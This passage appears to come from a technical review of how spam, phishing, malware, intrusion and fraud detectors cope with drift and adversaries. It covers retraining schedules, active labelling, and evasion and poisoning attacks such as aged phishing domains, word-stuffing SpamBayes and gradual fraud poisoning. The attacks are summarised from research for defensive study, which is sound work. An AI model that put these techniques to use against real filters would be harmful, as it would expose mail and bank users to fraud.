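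Google also checks advertisers' identities. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, 98% of the ads people saw in Australia in 2025 came from verified advertisers. A banned advertiser who faces this check needs a new identity as well as new wording to return.

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* states that the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, more than 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage excludes harmful advertisements that Google never caught. Up to 83 million of the advertisements it did catch could also have run before being removed.

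Google also reports 80% fewer incorrect suspensions of advertisers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that total suspensions fell from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025, which would reduce mistakes even if the system were no more accurate. If the 80% refers to the number of mistakes, the share of suspensions that were incorrect still fell by about two-thirds. Google does not say how it counts a mistake, or whether it trains Gemini on simulated attacks.

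Google still uses expert judgement and account features, as it did in the 2011 system, and it acts on user reports about advertisements, as it did for Gmail in 2007. The main changes are that a language model now reads much of the material and that Google more often reviews advertisements before they run.

### What refitting cannot fix

A filter gives the same verdict to any two messages with the same feature values, however often the developer refits it. For each combination of values x, it can either block every such message or deliver every one. The least harm that any filter with those features can do is therefore

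Σₓ min[harm of a false positive × P(x, legitimate), harm of a false negative × P(x, spam)]

Refitting can bring a filter down to this minimum but not below it. A new feature splits messages that used to look identical into smaller groups, and the minimum falls if the best verdict differs between those groups.

Suppose a filter checks only whether a message mentions an invoice and whether it contains a link. Of 1,000 messages with both, 900 are legitimate and 100 are phishing. If a false positive does 10 units of harm and a false negative does 1, blocking them all does 9,000 units of harm and delivering them all does 100. The best filter using these two features would therefore deliver them all, even if it were trained on a million more labelled examples in the same proportions.

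An analyst then notices that 90 of the phishing links, but only 2 of the legitimate ones, lead to domains registered within the past week. Once the filter checks the registration date, it can block those 92 messages and deliver the rest. The harm falls to 2 × 10 + 10 = 30.

Attackers can respond to the new feature by waiting before they use a domain. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied malicious messages that employees at five companies reported between January and October 2024, after the messages had passed every commercial filter there. Half of the phishing domains had existed for at least 24 days, on average, when the messages arrived. Boulila and colleagues suspect that some attackers register domains early because filters treat new ones as suspicious. If every phisher in the example waited that long, the one-week check would catch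 nothing and the harm would return to 100.

If the analyst had recorded the domain's age in days instead of as a yes-or-no answer, retraining could have moved the cutoff to a month without a new feature, though the filter would also have blocked more legitimate new businesses. More detailed measurements give retraining more room to adapt. But even a detailed measure of age has limited use. Some security firms treat any domain under 90 days old as new, and about 80% of the domains in the study were younger than that, yet their messages still got through.

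Other attacks exploit the way a filter takes its measurements. Boulila and colleagues found a bug that attackers were using to stop email filters from extracting the web address in a QR code. A learner can't use the address until someone repairs the program that reads QR codes.

Language models reduce the need for people to invent text features, but they still can't tell a genuine invoice reminder from a phisher's word-for-word copy by the text alone. The evidence is in the sender's history, the account or the destination of the link, which may be why Google still uses account age and behaviour alongside Gemini's analysis of the advertisement.

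### Where the time goes

A developer who relies on retraining has to notice the attack, label examples, train the model, test it and release it. Training is often the quickest stage. In 2011, Sculley and colleagues could train models on large datasets within minutes by preparing the data on hundreds of machines and doing the final calculation on one.

Noticing an attack takes much longer. Boulila and colleagues cite measurements from 2020 in which a typical phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and anti-phishing organisations identified it nine hours after the first visit. Labelling adds to the delay. Employees at the five companies reported about 14,000 suspicious messages a month, which security experts had to examine to confirm only about 500 as malicious.

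Testing protects legitimate users from hasty updates. Google's advertising team released a retrained model only if it passed precision and recall tests on held-out data. After release, the team watched for sudden changes in features, scores and the share of advertisements blocked. Hand-written rules were faster because experts could act on a new discovery without first training a model.

Suppose victims arrive evenly over the 21 hours, and the developer needs nine hours to notice the attack and two more for everything else. The updated filter then protects those who arrive in the last ten hours, or 48% of the potential victims. Noticing the attack an hour earlier would protect almost another 5%, while fitting the model five minutes faster would add only 0.4%. An adversary-aware filter could also protect people during the first 11 hours, if it had predicted the attack correctly.

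Retraining helps less when an attack is very small. In Boulila and colleagues' study, employees reported only one message for half of the phishing domains. Learning to recognise such a domain may protect nobody else, so retraining helps only if the next attack shares some other feature with this one.

### Retraining without new labels

Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, tried to reduce the time spent noticing new spam tricks and labelling examples of them. They studied spam blogs, which mix copied text with advertisements or links to raise a site's search ranking. Their filter combined five classifiers, one each for words, short character sequences, outgoing links, link text and formatting tags. A spammer is unlikely to change all of these at once, so a new trick should fool some of the classifiers and make them disagree with the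 others.

The program measured how often each pair of classifiers agreed, which requires no correct labels. After every 100 blogs, it checked whether any pair's agreement had fallen below 95% of its original level. If so, it retrained either both classifiers in each of those pairs or only the classifier that appeared in the most of them. It used the ensemble's combined verdicts as labels for retraining. For comparison, Chinavle and colleagues repeated the test with correct labels from people.

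| What the program retrained | Accuracy with ensemble's labels | Retrainings | Accuracy with correct labels | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| The weakest classifier | 94.88% | 6.8 | 95.08% | 7 |
| All classifiers in weak pairs | 95.04% | 17.6 | 95.86% | 14.75 |
| Every classifier, every time | 95.14% | 65 | 96.4% | 65 |

With the ensemble's own labels, retraining only the weakest classifier was almost as accurate as constant retraining and took about a tenth of the work. Using correct labels instead reduced errors under constant retraining by about a quarter.

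The classifiers can also agree and all be wrong, as Chinavle and colleagues acknowledge. An attack that fools most of them would raise no alarm, and the ensemble would label it legitimate if something else triggered retraining. The test did not include spammers trying to beat the ensemble. Chinavle and colleagues trained the classifiers on blogs from 2005 and tested them on blogs from 2006 in random order. The two sets came from different sources, so some of the change was not due to time.

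### Spam from 2000 to 2016

How often a filter needs retraining depends partly on how quickly spam changes. For a University of Oregon thesis, *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year's spam and tested it on the other years. The spam came from an archive that collects mail sent to decoy addresses. The filter from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001, but those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well across the whole period. A filter trained on all the years did best.

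Words such as "viagra", "free" and "money" were among the strongest signs of spam in 2000 and 2001. In 2015 and 2016, the strongest signs included "ru", from Russian domain names, and "shift_jis", a way of encoding Japanese text. On this evidence, a spam filter could remain useful for years without an update.

That conclusion is probably too optimistic, because the legitimate mail never changed. All of it came from the energy company Enron, mostly from 2000 and 2001. A filter could do well by learning to recognise old Enron mail, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among its strongest signs of legitimacy. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda points out that the encodings may also have been important because the Enron mail was old. The test therefore provides little evidence of how many ordinary messages from 2016 an old filter would block. The result for 2000 may also have been poor because the archive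 held little spam from that year.

The thesis also simulated repeated attacks. In each round, a spammer who knew the current filter altered a new batch of spam within a fixed budget, and the developer then retrained the filter. When the spammer removed suspicious words, the filter trained on altered mail from every round so far performed best, while one that added only unaltered mail gradually got worse. This result supports keeping old attacks in the training data, at least when labels are correct and immediate. When the spammer added harmless words instead, filters that accumulated unaltered mail did about as well as those that accumulated altered mail, so the extra benefit of training on attacks depended on how the spammer altered the mail.

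### How real attackers behave

Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who can calculate the gradient, which shows how the classifier's score would change if each feature changed slightly. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used gradients and found none. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had given uncertain results for 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the remainder and found evasion techniques known for decades.

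Retraining on labelled examples is a natural remedy for pages unlike the training data. But the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The experts would not have seen an attack page that it classified as harmless with high confidence, so the sample is weaker evidence about the most successful attacks.

The researchers also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors whose workings they could not see. The winners and the third-placed team both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed fewer test queries, 320 against 608, but they were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Researchers usually measure attacks by counting queries, which therefore leaves out much of the human effort involved.

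Facebook's spam defences make it harder for spammers to probe its classifiers. The defences have several layers that combine learned models with other checks, so an attacker who beats one classifier may still be stopped by another layer. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated testing. The final response depends on more than one layer and isn't immediate, so spammers can't easily tell which of their changes affected it.

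Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection.

Survey evidence suggests that few outsiders have the access such attacks need. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both inspect their model and send it inputs, although about 35% described conditions that would allow an attack without inspecting the model. At most about a quarter allowed more than 1,000 queries. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed a median of about 25,000 even with a short word list, so many of these systems would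 have stopped that search. A public email service is more exposed because anyone can open an account and send it messages.

Grosse and colleagues report that an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found real cases of both evasion and poisoning. Organisations may miss many other attacks, since the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard they look. Most of the 28 organisations interviewed for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems.

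### What language models have changed

Spammers have adopted language models quickly. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, reports that AI wrote 51% of the spam the company detected in April 2025. It estimates the share at only about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier. Barracuda and its academic partners measured their detector's false positives on mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which they assumed people had written.

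The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to correct typing and grammar mistakes, not to change their strategies. The researchers also found attackers using it to produce several versions of the same email, which could weaken filters that look for repeated wording. The study did not measure whether spam now changes faster than developers can retrain their filters. Evidence that it does would most weaken the case for ordinary learners.

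Attackers could use language models to personalise phishing much more than they do. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails that a model tailored to each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. Personalising them cost very little. Yet *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that real targeted phishing emails scored only 8.6% for personalisation, while emails that language models wrote from people's social media posts scored between 75% and 92%. Language models also scored the emails, and people checked a sample of their labels.

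Rewording a message does not give the sender an older domain or a better reputation. Easy rewording therefore makes features outside the text more valuable, much as GAMER relies more on features that are hard to fake. Attackers can still buy or steal these features, or wait to acquire them, but a language model helps them less with this than with rewording.

### Simple attacks and stronger filters

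Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a real attacker chooses the cheapest strategy that works, so attackers who succeed with simple tricks have no reason to try difficult ones. Their current behaviour is therefore partly a result of current filters, and a filter that stopped the simple tricks might face different attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker who never calculates a gradient could still change an input at random, keep the version that does best and repeat. This is slower than following a gradient, but it needs only feedback from the system.

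As expected, attackers have adapted to email defences. When services began authenticating senders, spammers moved to reputable accounts. Boulila and colleagues found phishing pages that used commercial bot-detection services to hide from the programs that security companies send to inspect them. Both tactics bypassed the text classifier, so a filter that resisted every possible change of wording would not have worked any better against them.

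This evidence counts against adversary models that consider only small changes to a fixed set of features. It is weaker evidence against anticipating attackers in general. For example, an engineer who adds a check on domain age can predict that some phishers will wait until their domains are old enough to pass, and can record the exact age or plan another check before they do. This planning doesn't require calculating an equilibrium or changing the ordinary learner.

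Preparing for a more capable attacker makes sense when an attack can do a lot of harm before the filter is first updated. A provider facing bulk spam can usually wait for the first reports, and so avoid the loss of accuracy that Brückner and colleagues' equilibrium filters showed when there was no attack. But if a company's payroll administrator receives the only copy of a well-researched phishing email, the company may have no example to retrain on until the password has been stolen.

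## Malware and intrusion detectors over time

Research on Android malware provides figures for how much accuracy a detector loses between updates and how much retraining restores, which Google's accounts of its filters do not. Public archives hold millions of dated apps, so researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and then update it month by month with later ones.

### Why shuffled data overstate accuracy

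Many malware researchers used to shuffle apps from all dates, train on most of them and test on the rest, rotating until every app had served as test data. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this practice, called cross-validation, exaggerates a detector's performance. They tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. DREBIN is the linear detector that Herzog and colleagues also tested, and MaMaDroid examines how the functions in an app call one another.

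DREBIN's F1 was 91 out of 100 on shuffled data, but 58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. MaMaDroid's F1 fell from 83 to 32.

Malware comes in families of closely related apps, which explains much of the difference. Shuffling usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data, so the detector only has to recognise apps related to those it was trained on. In real use, the first members of a new family arrive before the detector has been trained on any of them.

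Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. The malicious and benign apps in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by noticing an Android function that did not exist when the malware appeared.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the real share, which they estimated at about 10% for Android.

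The third condition matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of benign apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones. If 900 are malicious, it raises 720 correct alarms and 2 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 82% to 99.7%, though the detector hasn't changed. In the experiment, one version of MaMaDroid scored 96 on later apps when 90% were malware and 30 when 10% were.

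To compare detectors over a long period, Pendlebury and colleagues used the area under time (AUT):

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. The result is close to a plain average. A detector that declines steadily from 90 to 30 gets 60, and so does one that stays at 60 throughout, so a developer also needs to look at the monthly scores.

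Tests that keep the data in chronological order can still mislead. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports striking differences in detector performance between two widely used Android datasets that cover the same period. Another version of that work, *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), warns of "lucky" splits, where the chosen dates happen to suit a detector, and recommends repeating the test with the training period moved forward. It adds that the 10% estimate may be out of date.

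### Choosing which apps to label

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested monthly retraining. With a correct label for every new app, DREBIN's AUT rose from 57.7 to 81.8, which closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between its scores on ordered and shuffled data. Retraining this way required about 72,000 labels over two years. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, while a large antivirus vendor may receive hundreds of thousands of new samples daily.

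Active learning spends this limited effort on the apps that should teach the detector most:

1. The current detector scores the month's new apps.
2. A program selects the ones the detector is least certain about. For a linear detector, these are the apps closest to its threshold.
3. Analysts label the selected apps.
4. The developer adds them to the training data and updates the detector.
5. The updated detector classifies the next month's apps, and the cycle starts again.

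| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | DREBIN, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| 1% | 709 | 70.8 | 45.6 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 82.1 | 67.4 |
| All | 71,988 | 81.8 | 67.9 |

Labelling about 30 apps a month gave DREBIN more than half the benefit of labelling every app, and labelling a quarter of the apps gave it the full benefit. Pendlebury and colleagues also let the detectors set aside apps they could not classify with confidence. Without retraining, this raised DREBIN's AUT to 71.7 but left 10,283 apps for someone to inspect, and it lowered MaMaDroid's AUT to 28.0.

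Selecting apps for analysts to label by uncertainty fails when a detector gives wrong verdicts with high confidence. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, describe such a failure with Mecor, a family of ransomware. In June 2014, an ordinary linear detector and their new detector both missed every Mecor app. The family accounted for 47% of all the malware missed that month. The ordinary detector's confidence was so high that it sent no Mecor apps to the analysts, and its performance stayed low for the rest of the year. The new detector selected some in June, and its F1 recovered from 83 to 94 in July.

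Chen and colleagues' detector represents each app as a point in space. Training pulls malicious apps from the same family close together, keeps those from different families within a distance m, and pushes malicious and benign apps at least 2m apart. For each new app, the detector predicts a class and checks how well that prediction fits the known labels of the nearest training apps. An app that lands between the malicious and benign groups has neighbours of both kinds, so the prediction fits badly and the app goes to an analyst.

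They tested this on one collection from July 2013 to December 2018 and another from July 2020 to December 2021, each with 10% malware:

| Labels per month | 2013–2018: malware missed | 2013–2018: F1 | 2020–2021: malware missed | 2020–2021: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 89.2 | 27.7% | 79.9 |
| 100 | 13.7% | 90.4 | 27.4% | 80.1 |
| 200 | 9.4% | 92.7 | 27.7% | 80.5 |
| 400 | 7.8% | 93.5 | 21.5% | 85.8 |

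The detector wrongly flagged at most about 0.5% of benign apps throughout. On the older collection, a detector without updates missed 38% of malware, and the best earlier method missed 14% with 200 labels a month. On the newer collection, raising the number of labels from 50 to 200 made almost no difference.

These figures depend on the assumption that analysts are quick and always right. Chen and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and used verdicts from long after each app appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues report that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle. In the experiments, the detector therefore received labels within a month, though antivirus companies may have needed much longer to reach them.

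A detector that labels its own training data avoids the wait for labels. This worked fairly well for Chinavle and colleagues' spam-blog filter. But Chen and colleagues cite DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updated itself this way. Later research found that it quickly corrupted its own training.

### Apps up to 2025

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran the longest recent test, using 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and never updated them. A LightGBM detector using features from each app's code and manifest, which lists the permissions the app requests, scored an F1 of 91.6 on apps from 2014, 40.3 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7 on those from 2018 onwards.

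The detector's ability to rank apps, measured by AUC, declined less than its F1, from 98.4 to 84.0. Some of the fall in F1 therefore probably came from a threshold that did not suit the newer apps. Adjusting the threshold takes far fewer labels than relearning thousands of weights.

Kamol and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' method with 400 labels a month. It scored 95.9, 87.0 and 70.5 over the same three periods. Monthly updates thus roughly doubled the F1 on recent apps, but still left it well below the 93.5 that the method had achieved on apps from 2013 to 2018. Other tests with 400 labels a month also gave lower scores on newer apps:

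| Experiment | Dates of test apps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | July 2013 to December 2018 | 93.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | July 2020 to December 2021 | 85.8 |
| Kamol and colleagues, same method | 2018 to 2025 | 70.5 |
| Herzog and colleagues, without the constraint or an attacker | July 2022 to December 2024 | 48.1 |

The table suggests that a developer should not expect a detector to match the older results on current apps. It does not measure a steady decline, because the experiments used different collections with different shares of malware, and Chow and colleagues' results show how much the choice of dataset can matter.

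Kamol and colleagues drew up their list of code and manifest features from 2013 apps alone, so the detectors could not use a permission that Android introduced later. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which adding new features did little to counter drift. Kamol and colleagues also tried features obtained by running each app in a sandbox and by mapping its function calls. Combining several kinds of features raised the F1 of a never-updated LightGBM detector from 35.7 to 47.9 on the newest apps. With monthly updates, the combination scored 70.0, no better than the original features alone.

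Windows malware may be an easier case than Android malware. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) found smoother performance on a Windows collection than on an Android one. In both, F1 often fell when the features lost their usual association with malware or benign software. Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, found that language models detected Android malware well when given a few labelled examples, but drift still affected them.

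### What an update can break

*Exposing the Limitations of Machine Learning for Malware Detection Under Concept Drift* (Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining improved malware detection only marginally and made detectors worse at recognising benign software.

The Android experiments contradict the first half of that finding, since even a few labels a month produced large gains. The starting point may explain some of the disagreement, because a detector last trained in 2013 can improve far more from an update than one trained a month ago.

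Chen and colleagues' results do give the second half some support. When they increased the ordinary linear detector's monthly labels from 50 to 400, the share of malware it missed fell from 16.9% to 12.9%, but the share of benign apps it wrongly flagged rose from 0.61% to 0.90%. In a set of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, the detector with more labels would catch about four more malicious apps and wrongly flag two or three more benign ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false positive does. Their own detector also missed less malware as it received more labels, but its false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%, so retraining does not have to increase false positives.

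An updated detector can also catch more malware overall but miss samples the old version caught, leaving some users less protected than before. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* found that up to 3% to 6% of malware could escape detection in this way after an update. The paper's remedy discourages the new version from misclassifying samples the old one classified correctly. It roughly halved these reversals while keeping detection strong.

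### How much of the decay is a response to detectors

In *Approaches to adversarial drift*, Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) studied how much of the change in malware comes from attackers. According to Baqazi's summary, they included changes that attackers make only to ease later evasion. They divided a malware collection into two periods of 60,000 malicious programs each, and concluded that developers should respect the chronological order of the data and avoid random cross-validation. They also proposed training separate classifiers for different malware families, to limit how far one attacker's campaign can affect the whole system. However, comparing two periods measures all the change between them, including change that attackers didn't cause.

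Researchers disagree about whether adaptation by malware authors or ordinary change causes more drift. *LAMDA* (2025), which presents a collection of more than a million Android apps, calls malware authors' adaptive strategies the most significant source. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's features with those from 2013, separately for malware and benign apps, and found that the benign apps had changed more. The difference was greatest in the structure of function calls, probably because Android's functions and developers' habits had changed. Developers of benign apps have no reason to fool a malware detector, so the change in their apps is ordinary drift.

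Even so, how far features move is a poor guide to how many errors the movement causes. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured the errors directly in a Windows experiment, leaving one group of benign programs, all built with the same Microsoft tools, out of the training data and then testing detectors on them. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, marked 29.9% of these unfamiliar programs for further inspection, compared with 0.09% of familiar benign programs. A LightGBM detector that used structural features was hardly affected.

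No attacker caused those false alarms. Unfamiliar benign software alone can ruin one detector and barely affect another, so the share of decay caused by adversaries varies between detectors.

The archives are also a poor record of successful evasion. Kamol and colleagues labelled an app benign if no antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. Malware that evades every program is therefore labelled benign, and malware flagged by only one to three programs is excluded. Some of the remaining malware may have been adapted to evade commercial antivirus products, but its developers never saw the detectors in these experiments.

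New malware families may also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the detector. Mecor caused a sudden loss of accuracy, but its creators may only have wanted to start a ransomware business. An antivirus company could look for signs that malware writers are responding to its detector by checking whether malware changes faster just after each update than at other times. None of these studies had the data to do that, so it remains unknown how much of the measured decay came from attackers adapting to detectors.

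### Later samples and deliberate evasion

Another way to separate the two causes is to replay real apps in date order and add a simulated attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) did this with Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven kinds of classifier. Its simulated attacker trained a logistic regression model on the same data as the detector, worked out which small changes would fool that model, and tried them on the detector.

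As the gap between the training and test years grew, the detectors became less accurate on both untouched and altered apps. In some settings, particularly with permissions and similar features, the attacks also succeeded more often. Retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss of robustness, but the detectors were still less robust than one tested on apps from its own training year. That standard is demanding because a deployed detector never has a full year's labels before the year is over. The attacks altered lists of feature values instead of working apps, so some of the changes might be impossible to make in practice.

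A detector can succeed against ordinary drift and still fail against evasion. Monthly retraining raised DREBIN's score by 24 points in Pendlebury and colleagues' test, but DREBIN scored zero under Herzog and colleagues' attack, even though its training data included the attacked apps.

Retraining may nevertheless hinder an attacker whose information is out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on detectors that inspect network traffic for break-ins. They retrained three detectors daily on a mix of old and new traffic, without any simulated attacks. Their attacker knew everything about the detector on the first day and used its gradients to alter the traffic data, but then had to use the same knowledge against the retrained versions. The table gives accuracy under an attack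 that takes many small steps along the gradient:

| Detector | No attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

One round of retraining undid most of the damage, even though the detectors had not been trained on any altered examples. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to retraining shifting the boundary between the classes, so that changes tailored to the old boundary no longer work against the new one.

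About half of the test traffic was benign, so an attacker who disguised only malicious traffic could not have pushed accuracy much below 50%. The SVM's accuracy fell to 15%, so the attack must also have altered benign traffic, which a real intruder would have little reason to do. The SVM's complete recovery is surprising, because each new version learned partly from the same data as the last, and in the Android study attacks computed on one model could still affect quite different ones. The traffic came from a 2018 laboratory dataset with known labelling problems, and the test lasted only three days.

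In Herzog and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attacker always had full knowledge of the current detector, and monthly retraining helped substantially only once the training data included the attacked apps. The two experiments suggest that routine updates work against an attacker who cannot keep up with them, but that defending against a better-informed attacker requires training on examples of the attack itself.

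This also helps to reconcile elShehaby and Matrawy's results with Abusnaina and colleagues' pessimism. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether an attack built against an earlier version of a network detector still works after the detector is updated. Abusnaina and colleagues were concerned with malware that keeps changing and with newly emerged families. An update can break an attack that depended on the old version's exact weights without making the detector much better at recognizing new malware.

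Many attackers don't need to know the detector's weights. An intruder can add random padding to network packets without knowing anything about the detector, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to this tactic. Such padding is unreliable, though, because random changes can make malicious traffic easier to detect.

Entirely new kinds of attack may be a greater problem for intrusion detectors than small changes to old ones. Canale built a simulated company network with 26 types of attack and set up the detection rules when only 16 of them existed. The complete system, which used a language model to review some of the alerts, found 57% of attacks in new simulations, but only 17% of those whose types were not used to tune the rules. Missing new attacks also hinders retraining, because somebody has to notice a new attack before analysts can label examples of it.

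## How attackers exploit retraining

Retraining a detector on incoming data exposes it to poisoning as well as evasion. Anyone who sends mail, opens accounts or makes payments supplies part of the next training set. The effect of those examples depends on their labels, which may come from analysts, users, or the current detector when nobody corrects it. If the new detector accepts slightly more than the old one, the attacker can submit more extreme examples in the next round.

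*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) notes that some attackers want the detector to let malicious inputs through, while others want it to block so many legitimate inputs that people switch it off.

### Spam that makes a filter block real mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tried to make people switch off SpamBayes, a free spam filter. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail, and that all the attacker's messages are labelled as spam in the training data. Those labels are correct, so more careful labelling would not prevent the attack.

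The attack messages contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 10 of the legitimate ones and no spam. Without SpamBayes's correction for rare words, the word's score is 0. After the filter retrains with 101 attack messages containing the word, the score rises to 0.91. A common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages rises only from 0.20 to 0.23. But most words are rare, and a typical message contains several rare ones.

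In one experiment, adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 made the spam filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were few but long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

An attacker who wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, needs far fewer words. With 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in each target message was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets.

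### A little more each week

Huang and colleagues also describe a detector for floods of network traffic. It has no labels, so it learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. An attacker who adds traffic during training can make large swings look normal. When average traffic was raised by 10%, the share of later attacks that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

In a longer version of the experiment, the developer retrained the detector every week, after removing any traffic that the current detector flagged. The attacker started with small additions and increased them by a fixed percentage each week. The detector didn't flag the small additions, so they stayed in the training data. The next detector therefore accepted more and flagged less of the following week's traffic. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% did serious damage within a few weeks. Smaller increases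 took much longer but were harder to notice.

Keeping old data slows this attack. Suppose a detector accepts anything within a distance R of the average of its n training points, and an attacker keeps adding points at the edge of that range. Each new point moves the average by about R divided by the number of points so far, so the steps keep getting shorter. Moving the average by a distance D takes about

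n × (e^(D/R) − 1) new points

If the training set starts with 1,000 points, an attacker needs about 19,000 more to achieve a shift of 3R. If old data fade so that each new point always has a weight of 1/1,000, the same shift takes only 3,000. Huang and colleagues report from their earlier work the same exponential growth in the number of points needed, with the usual drawback of adapting more slowly to legitimate change.

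Bank fraudsters can work in the same gradual way and profit at every step. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated a fraudster who controls customers' accounts and makes transfers that resemble their past payments. When the detector passes these transfers, they enter its training data as legitimate, and it may accept larger ones after the next update.

The simulation used real transactions from two bank datasets, along with synthetic fraud, and included thirty victims. A fraudster with full knowledge of the detector went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros. When the fraudster had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attacks 55% to 91% of the time, but average losses still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. Some attacks lasted a couple of months, so detecting them eventually was not enough to prevent large losses.

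*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022) gave the fraudster better methods and tested eight kinds of detector, updated every week or every two weeks. Each attack had 15 victims and lasted up to eight weeks. Against detectors updated every two weeks, a cautious fraudster with full knowledge stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through domestic transfers. Foreign transfers, which look more suspicious, brought in only about €70,000 to €175,000.

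Frequent updates give a fraudster more chances to shift the detector, but infrequent updates are not safe either. Ventura found that increasing only the size of the transfers worked especially well against detectors updated every two weeks.

### Labels from the people under investigation

Attackers can also control the source of the labels. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied websites that pay people to post spam on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It identified 28,947 workers' accounts from records of completed jobs that two of these sites published. It then trained detectors on 35 features, such as how often other users commented on an account's posts and whether the account posted in bursts. The best detector was 95% accurate, or 99% for the most professional workers.

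The site owners could spoil this training data by adding ordinary users' accounts to their records. Wang and colleagues simulated this by mislabelling ordinary accounts as workers. When there were as many mislabelled accounts as real workers, the false-positive rate rose by more than 10 percentage points for two methods based on decision trees and by less than 5 for one kind of support vector machine. Carefully chosen accounts did more damage and could raise error rates by more than 20 points. For example, adding accounts whose posts received many comments made the detectors more likely to flag popular users.

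The owners could instead make their workers behave more like ordinary users. In the simulations this raised error rates by at most about 4 points, because the training data still described the workers accurately. False labels did more harm because they described people the detector would never need to catch. Wang and colleagues also found that the detectors for professional workers, which started out more accurate, lost a larger share of their original performance than those for all workers.

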